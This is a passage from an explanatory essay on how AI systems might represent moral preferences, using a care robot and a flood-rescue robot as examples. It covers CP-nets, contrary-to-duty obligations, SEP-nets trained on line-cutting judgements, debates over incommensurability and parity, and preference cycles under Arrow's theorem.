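| 4 | Emergency, treat, report |
| 5 | Emergency, treat, silent; emergency, wait, report |
| 6 | Emergency, wait, silent |

The net ranks 26 of the 28 pairs, all except the two whose outcomes share a level. In an emergency, the robot makes one mistake if it treats the patient and stays silent, and a different one if it waits and reports. The tables don't determine which mistake is worse, because preferences that hold all else equal imply nothing about trade-offs between features.

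The order also ranks the robot's worst conduct without an emergency above its best conduct during one. This is reasonable as a ranking of how well things are going for the patient, but useless for judging the robot, which can't choose whether there is an emergency.

It is tempting to make the robot indifferent about the emergency instead, but this produces a contradiction. With reporting held fixed, the preferences would be

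(emergency, treat) ≻ (emergency, wait) ~ (no emergency, wait) ≻ (no emergency, treat) ~ (emergency, treat),

so treating in an emergency would be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues warn against this combination of indifference about a feature and preferences that depend on it. The designer can safely leave the emergency table empty. The outcomes then form two separate groups of four, with five ranked pairs in each, and the net makes no comparisons between the groups.

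*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) points out that CP-nets cannot express every order. Suppose treatment has strict priority over reporting in an emergency, so that "treat, silent" is better than "wait, report". No CP-net can rank these two outcomes while also making reporting better than silence both when treating and when waiting. The only improving flip from "wait, report" leads to "treat, report", and no improving flip leads from there to "treat, silent".

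Yet the arrows can create priorities that nobody stated. Suppose the designer decides that in an emergency, silence is better after treatment, because the patient will soon be well enough to choose whom to tell. If the robot waits, reporting is still better. Reporting now depends on treatment too, and the order in an emergency becomes

(treat, silent) ≻ (treat, report) ≻ (wait, report) ≻ (wait, silent).

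The second outcome violates only the preference about reporting and the third violates only the preference about treatment, but the net ranks the second higher. Boutilier and colleagues call it "somewhat surprising" that violating a parent's preference is worse than violating its child's. A designer who adds an arrow to record context should therefore check which new comparisons it implies.

### Finding the best outcome and comparing two outcomes

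The best outcome is easy to find if the graph has no cycles. The procedure starts with the features that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and works down the arrows. Features the agent cannot control keep their actual values. In an emergency, the robot first sets the emergency feature to its actual value, then chooses to treat and then to report. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best available outcome in a number of steps proportional to the number of features.

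The proof assumes that every combination of the remaining values is possible. If the robot has time to treat the patient or phone his daughter, but not both, then "treat, report" is unavailable. The maximal options are now "treat, silent" and "wait, report", which the original net does not rank against each other. In a larger net with such restrictions, the system may need to compare particular outcomes, which can be much harder.

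To show that one outcome is better than another, a program has to find a chain of improving flips between them. Some features may have to flip back and forth many times. For two-valued features, how hard this is depends on the shape of the graph.

| Graph | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Tree, with at most one parent per feature | Time grows with the square of the number of features |
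| No loops even if the arrows' directions are ignored, and a limited number of parents | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

The first three results come from Boutilier and colleagues, and the last from Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. Acyclic nets are always consistent, but Goldsmith and colleagues also show that checking whether a cyclic net is consistent is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard.

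Loreggia and colleagues worry about an agent that must decide quickly between two options with catastrophic effects. This worry applies to large nets with many interlocking dependencies, but not to nets with three features or large tree-shaped nets.

For an acyclic net, a faster substitute is to sort any list of outcomes into an order that never contradicts the net. Boutilier and colleagues suggest this for a seller who wants to order products sensibly for a customer. For moral choices, sorting has the same drawback as giving each option a single score, because the list has to put "treat, silent" either above or below "wait, report".

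### Duties that apply after another duty is broken

Some duties apply only because somebody has broken another one. A supplier should deliver on time, and a supplier who delivers late should pay compensation. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Cattown, whose mayor forbids dogs. There should be a fence if there is a dog and no fence otherwise, and any fence should be white. In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, something is obligatory if it is true in every perfect world. Perfect worlds in Cattown have no dogs and therefore no fences, so the logic cannot yield a duty to put up a fence. It divides worlds only into perfect and imperfect, and a world with a dog is imperfect whether or not there is a fence.

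A CP-net can distinguish more levels. Its first table prefers no dog to a dog. The table for fences prefers a fence if there is a dog and no fence otherwise. Leaving out the colour, the order is

(no dog, no fence) ≻ (no dog, fence) ≻ (dog, fence) ≻ (dog, no fence).

If there is a dog, the sweep holds that fact fixed and selects a fence. The result still ranks below both outcomes without a dog, so the ranking still reflects the original breach. The care robot could have a similar duty to at least report what it did if it treats the patient when there is no emergency. The original net lacks this duty because it always ranks silence above reporting when there is no emergency, but an arrow from treatment to reporting would let the designer add it.

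The recommended choice depends on which facts the agent treats as fixed. An owner who could still give the dog away might treat its presence as fixed and simply build a white fence. The net ranks giving the dog away higher, but the sweep considers that option only if the dog feature is left open. An AI system can therefore treat its own past violations as fixed inputs, but it should not do the same with violations it is still planning.

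Calegari and colleagues also use the difference between indifference and a missing ranking to separate two kinds of permission. The mayor's rules explicitly allow people to have a cat or not, so the net ranks the two options equally. The rules don't mention bobcats, so the bobcat table is empty and the net leaves outcomes with and without a bobcat unranked. A resident can argue that he may keep a bobcat because no rule forbids it, but his permission is weaker than a cat owner's.

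An empty table differs from the gap between "treat, silent" and "wait, report", where the designer has stated a preference about each feature but not between the two combinations. Calegari and colleagues think gaps between combinations are easier to fix, because the designer can add a dependency. Filling an empty table requires new information about what the community wants. Many definitions of CP-nets don't allow empty tables, but generalised CP-nets (GCP-nets) do. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) uses them to develop the approach.

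### Ethical principles and personal preferences in one format

A patient may want something other than what ethics recommends. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) proposed adapting CP-nets and similar tools to represent ethical principles as well as preferences in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. Rossi's slides, *Moral Preferences*, justify using the same format for both on the grounds that an ethical theory can be seen as a function from a context to a partial order over actions, which is much like what a CP-net provides.

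Greene and colleagues ask whether a group decision could treat ethics as the preferences of one more "dummy agent". Under ordinary voting, the other agents could outvote it. They therefore want to replace voting with a procedure that prevents preferences from overriding ethical principles, and to make the most basic principles strict constraints. They also acknowledge that a rule such as "don't kill" doesn't refer to a machine's movements, so the machine must first work out which movements would amount to killing. No ordering of preferences solves this problem. A CP-net, similarly, can be applied only after something else has determined whether there is an emergency.

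*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) presents a less strict method, which measures the distance between the orderings that two CP-nets produce. One net represents the user's preferences and the other the ethical priorities. As *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) explains, the agent may follow the user's preferences if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, it searches the user's ordering for a compromise whose distance from the ethical decision is within a second threshold.

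For example, suppose that in an emergency the patient wants treatment but doesn't want his daughter to know. A simple distance counts the pairs of outcomes that the two orders rank in opposite ways. Among the four emergency outcomes, there are two such pairs:

- "treat, report" and "treat, silent"
- "wait, report" and "wait, silent"

If the first threshold allows only one reversal, the robot has to look for a compromise. The patient's favourite outcome, "treat, silent", differs from the ethically best outcome in one feature. If the second threshold allows one difference, the robot treats him and stays silent. If it allows none, the robot treats him and reports.

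Suppose another patient is happy for his daughter to know but doesn't want to be treated. His order also reverses two pairs, and his favourite outcome, "wait, report", differs from the ethical best in one feature. With the same thresholds, the robot leaves him untreated in an emergency. The simple count gives a breach of the duty to report the same weight as a breach of the duty to treat. Other distances may do better, and Loreggia and colleagues note that changing a feature's table can affect the order more or less depending on the feature's position in the graph. But that position doesn't measure moral importance, so a designer would still have to check what each threshold permits.

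Computing the exact distance is impractical for large nets, because the orders cover so many outcomes. Loreggia therefore provides fast approximations. In experiments, following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions as measured by the user's own preferences, but the experiments did not test whether the decisions were ethical.

### When people think a rule may be broken

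Context can also justify an exception to a rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, studied exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. In 2020 they recruited 407 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or an airport security check (6), and judged whether it was OK for somebody to cut in. In one deli scenario, a customer who is eating soup has dropped his spoon and needs another.

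Participants also estimated how cutting in would affect the first, middle and last person in line, the person cutting in, and everybody overall. They answered two further questions about how likely the situation was and what would happen if people were always allowed to cut in for that reason.

The verdicts did not follow a simple rule. Agreement varied gradually between scenarios, even after the researchers separated people who wanted the line's main service from people who wanted something else, such as a spoon. Verdicts correlated most strongly with estimates of what would happen if everybody cut in. The benefit to the person cutting in seemed to have no influence. Judgements at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, which did not differ significantly from each other.

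Awad and colleagues conclude that people sometimes apply a rule directly and sometimes reason about consequences or about what everybody could agree to. The correlations fit this account, but they also fit one in which people reach a verdict first and then adjust their estimates to match. Half the participants gave their estimates before their verdicts and half gave them after. The order made no significant difference to the verdicts in any scenario, but this doesn't decide between the two accounts.

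To model the data, Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets to Scenario-Evaluation-Preference networks, or SEP-nets, which have three layers.

- Scenario variables describe facts that the agent doesn't choose, here the location and the reason for cutting in. They have no preference tables.
- Evaluation variables are the estimates, such as the effect on the last person in line. They can depend on the scenario.
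- Preference variables can depend on both of the other layers. This study has only one, whether it is OK to cut in.

SEP-nets never compare outcomes from different scenarios. This solves the care robot's problem with emergencies, because "emergency" becomes a scenario variable. A direct arrow from the location to the verdict represents a quick rule, and a path through the estimates represents slower reasoning.

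SEP-Table, the simpler of two versions, divides the answers to each evaluation question into four bands. For each location, reason and band, it looks up the most common verdict in the training data. It then combines these verdicts roughly by majority vote, using the location to break ties. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times.

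| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SEP-Table | 78.7% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 78.7% |
| SEP-SVM (the other SEP-net) | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| Ensemble of 100 neural networks | 71.7% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 71.2% |

Awad and colleagues describe the SEP-nets as slightly better than XGBoost, but the accuracies are tied, and the small differences on other measures are well within the variation between test rounds. They also ran the competing models with default settings. The published precision and recall imply that participants allowed cutting about 42% of the time, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 58% of the time. SEP-Table clearly does better than that, and its structure is easier to inspect than XGBoost's.

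However, SEP-Table receives each participant's own estimates as input, so it predicts how people turn estimates into verdicts, not how they form the estimates. It also looks up results by reason, so it has no entry for a reason missing from the training data. This is a serious limitation, because Awad and colleagues wanted to capture how people judge exceptions they have never met. The study also uses a single yes-or-no preference variable, which leaves only two options to rank in each scenario, so it doesn't test whether a net can order many combinations of choices. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that more preference variables could make the model much more complex.

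The 2022 version of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues) presents the work as descriptive ethics, so the SEP-net represents which exceptions people accept, not which ones are justified.

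## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equally good?

Dominance does not rank carrying the man out of the flooded house (A) against helping him upstairs (B), and the care robot's net does not rank "treat, silent" against "wait, report". A better rule or a better-informed judge might rank every pair. But many philosophers think some pairs would stay unranked no matter how much anyone knew, because neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

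### The small improvement argument

The main argument for this view relies on testing whether a slight improvement to one option makes it better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Let L be the legal career, M the musical one and L+ the legal career with slightly higher pay.

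1. L is not better than M, and M is not better than L.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that L and M are not equally good. Together with premise 1, this means that none of the three usual relations holds between them.

Transitivity is needed only to rule out equality. Suppose that L ~ M. Then L+ ≿ L and L ≿ M, so L+ ≿ M by transitivity. If M ≿ L+ also held, then L ≿ M and M ≿ L+ would give L ≿ L+, again by transitivity, which contradicts premise 2. So L+ ≻ M, which contradicts premise 3. Somebody who rejects transitivity could therefore accept all three premises and still call the careers equally good. (Some chains of small changes do threaten transitivity, as the next section explains.)

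Raz turned the argument into a test, which Andersson and Herlitz discuss in *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Under this test, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and one of them could be improved without becoming better than the other.

The rescue robot's options pass this test under dominance, because the helmet makes A+ better than A but not better than B. However, this isn't evidence about morality, because dominance never weighs protection against consent and so makes the premises true automatically. Under a weighted sum, one of the premises is always false. If the weight on protection isn't 1/2, either A or B is better and premise 1 fails. If it is 1/2, A and B are equally good, so A+ is better than B and premise 3 fails. To use the argument against weighted sums, we need an independent reason to think that neither rescue is better and that adding the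 helmet to A wouldn't make it better than B.

### Different values are not enough

People often rank options that realise different values, so this difference alone does not make the careers incommensurable. Saving a patient is better than handing out chocolates, although one serves life and the other pleasure. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) imagines a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart even though one carves stone and the other wrote music. Incommensurability may not even require different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions John Stuart Mill's view that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, which might make two pleasures hard to rank against each other.

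The standard of comparison also matters. Nobody disputes that A is better for protection and B is better for consent. The dispute is only about which is morally better overall.

Regret isn't good evidence of incommensurability either. James Griffin pointed out that what we lose by choosing one option may be irreplaceable even when that option is clearly better. Somebody who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Similarly, if the robot carries the man out, it might wrong him in a way that no amount of safety makes up for, and still be choosing the better option.

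### Incomparability and parity

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. He also thought that some relationships depend on incomparability. Many people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, a person who treats companionship and money as exchangeable is incapable of real companionship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Ruth Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

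The more general objection is that the small improvement argument rules out only "better", "worse" and "equally good", so it establishes incomparability only if there are no other positive relations. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it, proposing parity as a fourth relation.

Chang's argument for parity supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative. The key premise is that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different but comparable things incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the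 three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth must hold, which is parity.

The key premise is false for dominance. If the robot's protection score for A falls from 5 to 2.1, A and B are still unranked. If it falls to 2, which is also B's score, B dominates A. Chang recognises this problem and restricts the premise to cases where the values can be balanced against each other. A designer therefore can't use the argument to relabel every gap in a dominance ordering as parity. The argument applies only if protection and consent can be traded off in a way that the dominance rule ignores.

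A second problem is that the argument resembles a sorites, a type of fallacy that relies on vague words. Somebody with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so somebody with a million pounds is not rich. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that Chang's key premise may be plausible for the same reason as the premise about the extra pound. Perhaps Mozart is definitely comparable with Talentlessi and definitely incomparable with Michelangelo, with a vague boundary somewhere in between. Chang argued that pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases, but this doesn't show that the boundary is sharp. If it is sharp, some small change does make a comparable pair incomparable. The key premise rules this out without giving the incomparabilist a reason to agree.

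I think this defeats the chaining argument as a proof of parity, but as Elson says, it doesn't show that parity is false. Parity also has some appeal as a description, because people discuss the relative merits of Mozart and Michelangelo, which would be odd if there were nothing positive to say about how they compare.

### Vagueness

In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, John Broome argues that premises 1 and 3 of the small improvement argument, which compare an option with its rival, are neither true nor false. "Better", like "bald" or "red", has borderline cases. Broome treats a vague word as a set of precise meanings, called sharpenings. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

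Suppose that each weight on protection between 0 and 1 gives an acceptable sharpening of "morally better" for the robot. A+ is definitely better than A, because it scores higher at every weight. B is better than A at weights below 1/2 and worse at weights above it, so it is indeterminate which is better. But at every weight, A is better, B is better or they are equally good, so it is definitely true that one of the three holds. Rabinowicz (2009) points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that the small improvement argument then fails to show that none of the three holds, because it can be indeterminate both whether A and B are equally good and whether A+ is better than B, even though A+ is definitely better than A.

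This view also explains why some options that are unranked against A seem closer than others to being better than it. Leaving a radio on the doorstep (C) is better than A at weights below 1/3, while B is better than A at weights below 1/2. So B comes closer than C to being better than A, as expected, because B is better than C. If A were simply incomparable with both B and C, neither would be closer.

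Broome originally also argued that vagueness leaves no room for definite incommensurability. His argument uses the "collapsing principle": if y is definitely not better than x, and it is not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is definitely better than y. Versions of B can range from a dangerous climb upstairs to a perfectly safe one. A is definitely better than the most dangerous version, and the safest version is definitely better than A. If the versions in between included a zone in which neither option is better and they are definitely not equally good, the zone's upper edge would presumably be vague. Just above the zone, there would be a version B* that is definitely not worse than A, but it would be indeterminate whether B* is better than A. The collapsing principle implies that B* is definitely better, which is a contradiction, so there is no such zone.

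The principle has counterexamples. Elson imagines someone who prefers to holiday in a large country rather than one that isn't large, but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better. But if France doesn't count as large, the two are equally good.

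In Erik Carlson's counterexample, which Rabinowicz endorses, two philosophers differ only in that Alf has rhetorical skills and Beth does not. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, but it definitely doesn't make anyone worse. So Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth.

In both counterexamples, the open question is whether one option is better than the other or equally good, so neither contains a definitely incommensurable pair. Rabinowicz adds a counterexample that does, in which adding a moderately happy person to the world makes it neither better, worse nor equally good, but adding a very happy person makes it better. At some level of happiness in between, it may be indeterminate whether the larger world is better than the original or incommensurable with it. Broome could reply that this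 example assumes the kind of gap he denies.

In his chapter, Broome accepts Elson's counterexample but considers it "highly contrived". He now relies more on the point about closeness and on an argument about sequences of choices, which belongs with the later discussion of choice over time.

Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that we can settle borderline cases by decree, but we can't settle hard moral comparisons that way. If Herbert is borderline bald and Jack has to sort him into one of two piles, he may as well flip a coin. If Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they don't really disagree. But if Jack flips a coin to decide that keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy, the question of which is better remains open, and Jill can still argue with him. A defender of vagueness could say that moral vagueness doesn't allow this sort of stipulation. Chang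 replies that we would then need a new account of vagueness, which is a fair demand. The objection matters for designers too, because choosing a weight of 0.6 for the robot does not make option A better by definition.

### Could there always be a complete ranking?

According to the epistemic view, A and B only seem incommensurable because we don't know enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Forrester (2022). The view is attractive because these are the cases people find hardest to judge, so failing to see which option is better is weak evidence that neither is.

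Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on her own taste, so it is hard to see what she could be missing. But nobody has that kind of authority over whether the robot should carry the man out. For such cases, Chang describes an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is better. This is less convincing than the coffee case, because a careful committee can still overlook something.

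Another version of the argument avoids judging any particular pair. Take two very different careers and vary the salary of one. That career is better than the other if its salary is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. Suppose that one dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary the career is neither better nor worse. It can't be equally good there either, because adding 50 cents would then make it better and removing 50 cents would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn a worse career into a better one. Someone who believes in a hidden complete ranking will reply that one dollar does do this at some point, and that we can't tell where.

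*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) argues that complete comparability follows from the logic of comparative words. If somebody invents the word "glof" and tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. Dorr and colleagues think that complete comparability also holds whatever the comparative word means. For "good", this means that if x and y are each at least as good as themselves, then x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x. The condition that each is at least as good as itself is there to exclude nonsense, such as comparing the number five with a song for hairiness.

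The robot's dominance ordering is not a counterexample, because "better" there means "at least as good on protection and on consent, and better on one of them". Dorr and colleagues discuss a similar case in which one book is more edifying than another but less entertaining, so neither is "at least as edifying and entertaining" as the other. They argue that this phrase joins two comparisons and is not a genuine comparative. Their claim is about "morally better", which a dominance rule may only partly capture.

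One of their arguments uses Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good, so two incomparable options must be either both good or both not good. If carrying the man out is a good action and leaving a radio is not, then carrying him out is better, even though dominance does not rank the two. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments that depend on this principle.

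The main objection to complete comparability is that any way of weighing the respects in which two options differ may be arbitrary. The philosopher Hans Kamp gave the example of Smith, who is better than Jones at solving mathematical problems but less quick-witted. Both abilities count towards cleverness, but the meaning of "clever" doesn't fix how much each one counts. Dorr and colleagues can accept that it is vague who is cleverer, since they allow a disjunction to be true even when it is vague which part is true. Their position is therefore compatible with the vagueness view and doesn't require a sharp hidden fact about every pair.

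The claim that any two options are comparable has surprising consequences. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl conclude in *Consequences of comparability* that all agents, even irrational ones, have complete preferences, and that there is almost always a unique thing we ought to do. They admit these claims "may seem absurd". For people who trust their judgement about the two careers more than they trust a general principle about comparatives, this is a reason to doubt the principle.

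### Permissible preferences in both directions

Rabinowicz defines value relations by the preferences it is fitting to have. One option is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two options are equally good if we are required to be indifferent. Two options are on a par if we may prefer either one to the other. A preference here is a disposition to choose, not a judgement that one option is better. Otherwise, a person who knew that two options were on a par could not prefer one without contradicting herself.

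Formally, let K be the set of all permissible preference orderings. For the robot, K might contain these three:

- A+ ≻ A ≻ B
- A+ ≻ B ≻ A
- B ≻ A+ ≻ A

Every ordering in K ranks A+ above A, so A+ is better. Some orderings rank A above B and others rank B above A, so A and B are on a par. A+ and B are also on a par. The helmet rules out preferring A to A+, but not preferring B to both. This reproduces the conclusions of the small improvement argument without treating parity as a mysterious extra relation.

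Orderings in K may also have gaps, where an agent has no settled disposition to choose. An agent can therefore have four attitudes to a pair of options: preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference and a gap. At least one must be permissible, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes. Two options are incomparable when only a gap is permissible. Rabinowicz's most promising example is *Sophie's Choice*, a novel in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Perhaps she should neither prefer one outcome nor be indifferent. Not everybody would agree, since the outcomes could be equally bad.

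Dorr and colleagues object to this analysis, which Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz have also defended together. Suppose that we may only prefer x to y or be indifferent between them. Then x ≿ y holds but y ≿ x does not, so x should be better. Yet we are not required to prefer x, so on Rabinowicz's definition it is not better. A designer could avoid this by letting x ≿ y hold when every ordering in K ranks x at least as high as y, and then deriving strict preference from ≿ in the usual way. But "better" would then no longer mean "what we are required to prefer".

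The analysis also needs an account of which preferences are permissible. If a preference for B over A is allowed only because A is not better than B, the set K adds nothing to the original judgement.

### What a system would have to store

Each view calls for a different formal object.

| View | Formal object | What it records about A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomparability | A partial order | Nothing |
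| Parity | A partial order with a fourth relation added | They are on a par |
| Vagueness | A set of complete orders, each a way to make "better" precise | It is indeterminate which is better |
| Ignorance | A probability distribution over complete orders | Each has some probability of being better |
| Permissible preferences | A set of permissible orderings, possibly with gaps | An agent may prefer either |

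None of these objects represents a plain tie. A designer who adds parity should also not give options on a par the same rank. That would give A+ and A the same rank, since both are on a par with B, even though A+ is better than A. Parity is therefore not transitive, unlike indifference in a transitive ordering.

The last three views could all use the robot's rankings from the table of weights, but they interpret them differently. On the epistemic view, one ranking is correct, and the system needs probabilities for which one it is. If every weight is equally likely to be the right one, B has a 1/2 chance of being better than A, and with the helmet, the chance that carrying the man out is better rises from 1/2 to 4/7. More evidence should change these numbers. If the problem is vagueness, more evidence about the flood could leave every ranking in the set, because no fact determines which sharpening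 is correct. If both preferences are permissible, designers who switch the robot from preferring A to preferring B have not corrected a mistake. On any of these views, a system that has to act on an unranked pair needs a rule for choosing as well as a set of rankings.

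## Can moral rankings run in circles?

A gap leaves the robot with two options it can't rank. In a cycle, it can rank every pair, but following the comparisons from one option leads back to that same option. The robot's learned clauses already produced a cycle, in which B beat A, A beat D and D beat B. More natural rules can also produce cycles.

### When most values decide

Suppose the robot also has to save time for the neighbours. Leaving a radio (C) is quickest, carrying the man out (A) takes longer, and persuading him to go upstairs (B) takes longest.

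| Value | Order of options, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Protection from harm | A, B, C |
| Respect for consent | B, C, A |
| Time for the neighbours | C, A, B |

No option now dominates another. The robot could instead prefer whichever option is better on most values. A beats B on protection and time, B beats C on protection and consent, and C beats A on consent and time. The robot's preferences then form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, although the order on each value is complete and transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

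No option in such a loop is optimal or even maximal. If the robot compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the starting pair determines the result. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, notes that people often choose this way, for example by test-driving seven cars and discarding the loser of each comparison. The method is sound only if "better than" is transitive.

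Cycles can arise even if a designer avoids combining values by majority rule, which counts them all equally and ignores the size of each difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a more attractive red ball than box 2, box 2 has a more attractive green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a more attractive blue ball than box 1. A buyer who is indifferent to all the other differences prefers box 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The cycle arises because her indifference within each colour isn't transitive. For example, she prefers red ball 1 to red ball 2 but is indifferent between red ball 3 and either of them. A robot that ignores differences too small for its sensors could have the same problem.

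### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five, which become the following when values replace voters:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and transitive orders on the values.
- Ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
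- Weak Pareto: if x is better than y on every value, x is better overall.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single value such that whatever is better on that value is always better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of x and y depends only on how x and y compare on each value, not on how they compare with a third option.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five. Majority comparison fails only the ordering condition.

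The proof uses Condorcet's pattern again. A group of values is decisive if, for any x and y, x is better than y overall whenever it is better on every value in the group. By weak Pareto, all the values together are decisive. Split any decisive group of two or more values into two parts. Suppose the order from best to worst is x, y, z on the first part, y, z, x on the second, and z, x, y on any values outside the group. Then y ≻ z overall, because y is better than z on every value in the group. If x ≻ z overall, the overall ranking of that pair matches the first part, even though all the other values put z above x. If not, z ≿ x by completeness, so y ≻ x by transitivity, which matches the second part even though all the other values put x above y.

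A group that prevails in this way on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose the group prevails for x over y, and x is better than z on every value in the group. By independence, the position of y doesn't affect the ranking of x and z, so we can put y between x and z on the group's values and above both on all the others. Then x ≻ y because the group prevails, y ≻ z by weak Pareto, and x ≻ z by transitivity. Similar steps cover the other pairs. Every decisive group of two or more values therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument leaves a single value that always prevails.

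The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values. She argued that a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, whereas a voter could have had different preferences, so a rule for combining values need not cover every possible combination of rankings. Her objection is convincing for a single flood. But a designer writes one rule for many floods, and the quickest option may differ from house to house, so the rule may still have to cover many combinations.

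Other versions of the theorem apply to a single combination of orders. They replace independence with a neutrality condition, which requires that two pairs of options be ranked the same way overall if they have the same pattern of comparisons. This condition is easy to reject for values, because it would treat saving a life over a mild objection the same as tying somebody up to prevent a bruise. Both are better on protection and worse on consent.

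### Ways out of the theorem

The rules covered by Arrow's theorem can use only the order of the options on each value. A weighted sum also uses the size of the differences, so it can produce a complete and transitive ranking without a dictator. But Sen showed that even when a rule uses these sizes, the impossibility remains unless one person's gains can be compared with another's, and the same holds for values. In a weighted sum, the weights make gains on different values comparable.

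Grades require less information. Suppose the designer grades each option on each value and ranks the options by their middle grade.

| Option | Protection | Consent | Time | Middle grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Good | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B | Acceptable | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable |
| C | Terrible | Good | Good | Good |

This method meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, if the number of values is odd and a "good" for consent means the same as a "good" for time. If the standards can differ between values, a closely related impossibility result applies. The method also ranks the radio first even though it is terrible for protection, because the middle grade does not depend on how bad the worst one is.

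Another way to avoid circular rankings is to let one value always prevail, as strict priority does. The top value is then a dictator in Arrow's sense. Always putting protection from harm first is a recognisable moral view, even though giving one voter the same power would be undemocratic.

The designer can also accept an incomplete result. Dominance is transitive and satisfies every condition except completeness, but it doesn't rank any of the three options here. Calling every conflict a tie would complete the order and keep strict preference transitive. Indifference would not be transitive, however, because A+ and A would both tie with B but not with each other. Allan Gibbard proved that if only strict preference has to be transitive, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group of voters a veto. Here, each value would have a veto.

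Finally, the combination of rankings that produces a cycle may never occur. Duncan Black proved that majorities never cycle when an odd number of rankings all have a single peak along the same line, meaning that the options get worse in each direction away from the best one. From least to most forceful, the options here are C, B, A. Along this line, the ranking on protection has a single peak at A, and the ranking on consent has one at B. The ranking on time does not have a single peak, because C is best, B is worst and A is in between. If going upstairs (B) were quicker than carrying the man out (A), the order on time would be C, B, A, and majority comparison would give B ≻ C ≻ A.

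### Torture and mosquito bites

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that even judgements about a single kind of harm can form a cycle. Their "spectrum arguments" use long series of small changes. Temkin's example concerns very long lives, all with at least fifteen mosquito bites a month.

1. The first life also includes two years of excruciating torture.
2. In the second life, the pain is slightly less intense but lasts two, three or five times as long. Almost everybody judges the first life better.
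3. The same judgement applies to each later step, until the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month for most of a very long life.
4. By transitivity, the first life is better than the last.
5. But almost everybody thinks that sixteen bites a month are better than fifteen bites and two years of torture.

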